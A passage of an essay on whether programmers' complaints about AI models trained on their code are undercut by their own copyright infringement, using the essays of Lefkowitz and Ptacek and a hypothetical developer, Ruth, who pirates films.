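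Glyph Lefkowitz, a Python programmer, argues against the exemption for artists. In *Programming Isn't Special* he writes that artists understand AI is bad for art, and asks why programmers don't see that they are artists too. He answers the usual objection, that code merely does a job, by saying that most art does too. He cites the critic John Berger's account of an art historian who wrote almost ecstatically about a group portrait that a poor old painter had made because officials paid him for it. Most writing is advertising copy and most live music is background noise in bars, yet people still think of writers and musicians as creative.

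His own best-known work is Deferred, a way of organising programs that have to wait for something, such as a reply from another computer. The existing method worked, but he found it ugly and tedious. He calls his alternative a poem about the problem, though not necessarily a great one. Other programmers adapted the idea until it became a standard part of JavaScript.

Ptacek could accept all of this, because he faults programmers for their conduct, and a poet who pirates films is open to the same criticism as a plumber who does. Lefkowitz mainly worries that programmers who hand over all their routine work will never get the practice they need to write something good. He isn't making an argument about licences either.

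But Suresh does expose a problem with Ptacek's exemption for artists. If the exemption depends on conduct, Ptacek should show that artists have behaved better than developers, and he offers no evidence that they have. Musicians sample records and illustrators sell fan art, sometimes without permission. If it depends on code being functional, it covers too much, because Ptacek himself describes the typical artist as someone who produces competent work to order for magazine covers and games. Suresh reasonably asks whether the essay leaves the arts out.

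Ptacek's remark about data structures is sounder. Copyright gives functional code less protection than a novel, and nobody should be possessive about a standard way to sort a list. But this is an argument about what Ruth owns, and it applies equally to programmers who have never pirated anything.

### Ruth's films

Suppose Ruth downloads 50 pirated films a year. She writes an angry post after finding that Orlo trained its model on her GPL library and gives customers her `to_seconds` function without her copyright notice. How much of the post should her readers discount?

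They should not discount any of the facts. If Ruth shows a prompt and the output, other people can repeat the test. Orlo should take her report as seriously as one from someone who pays for every film they watch, because its customers face the same risk either way. In court, Orlo could try the defence of "unclean hands", which can defeat a claim by someone who has behaved badly. But American judges normally require the bad behaviour to be connected with the dispute, and Ruth's films have nothing to do with her library.

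If she writes that nobody should ever copy a work without its owner's permission, her readers can fairly object that she downloads films without permission. The studios set conditions for their films just as she did for her code. Giving her code away for free doesn't answer the objection, since the studios are as entitled to ask for money as she is to ask for source code. She can still make the argument if she admits that her downloads are wrong too, although it would be more convincing if she also stopped downloading.

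She has a stronger case if she objects that Orlo took shared code and closed it off. She has never released a film as her own or charged anyone to watch one, so she hasn't done what she condemns. But if she uses BitTorrent, her computer normally uploads parts of each film to strangers while it downloads the rest, so she is also distributing copies.

She should be careful about asking for equal enforcement. If the studios registered their films in time, a year of downloads could cost her $37,500 at the statutory minimum of $750 per work. Her library would probably count as one work, and she could get the $750 minimum for it only if she had also registered in time and Orlo had no fair use defence.

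The films are therefore a poor reason to dismiss her complaint. It would be much weaker if she had pasted `to_seconds` from a Stack Overflow answer without credit, as many programmers do. She would then be blaming Orlo for what she had done herself, and the function wouldn't be hers.
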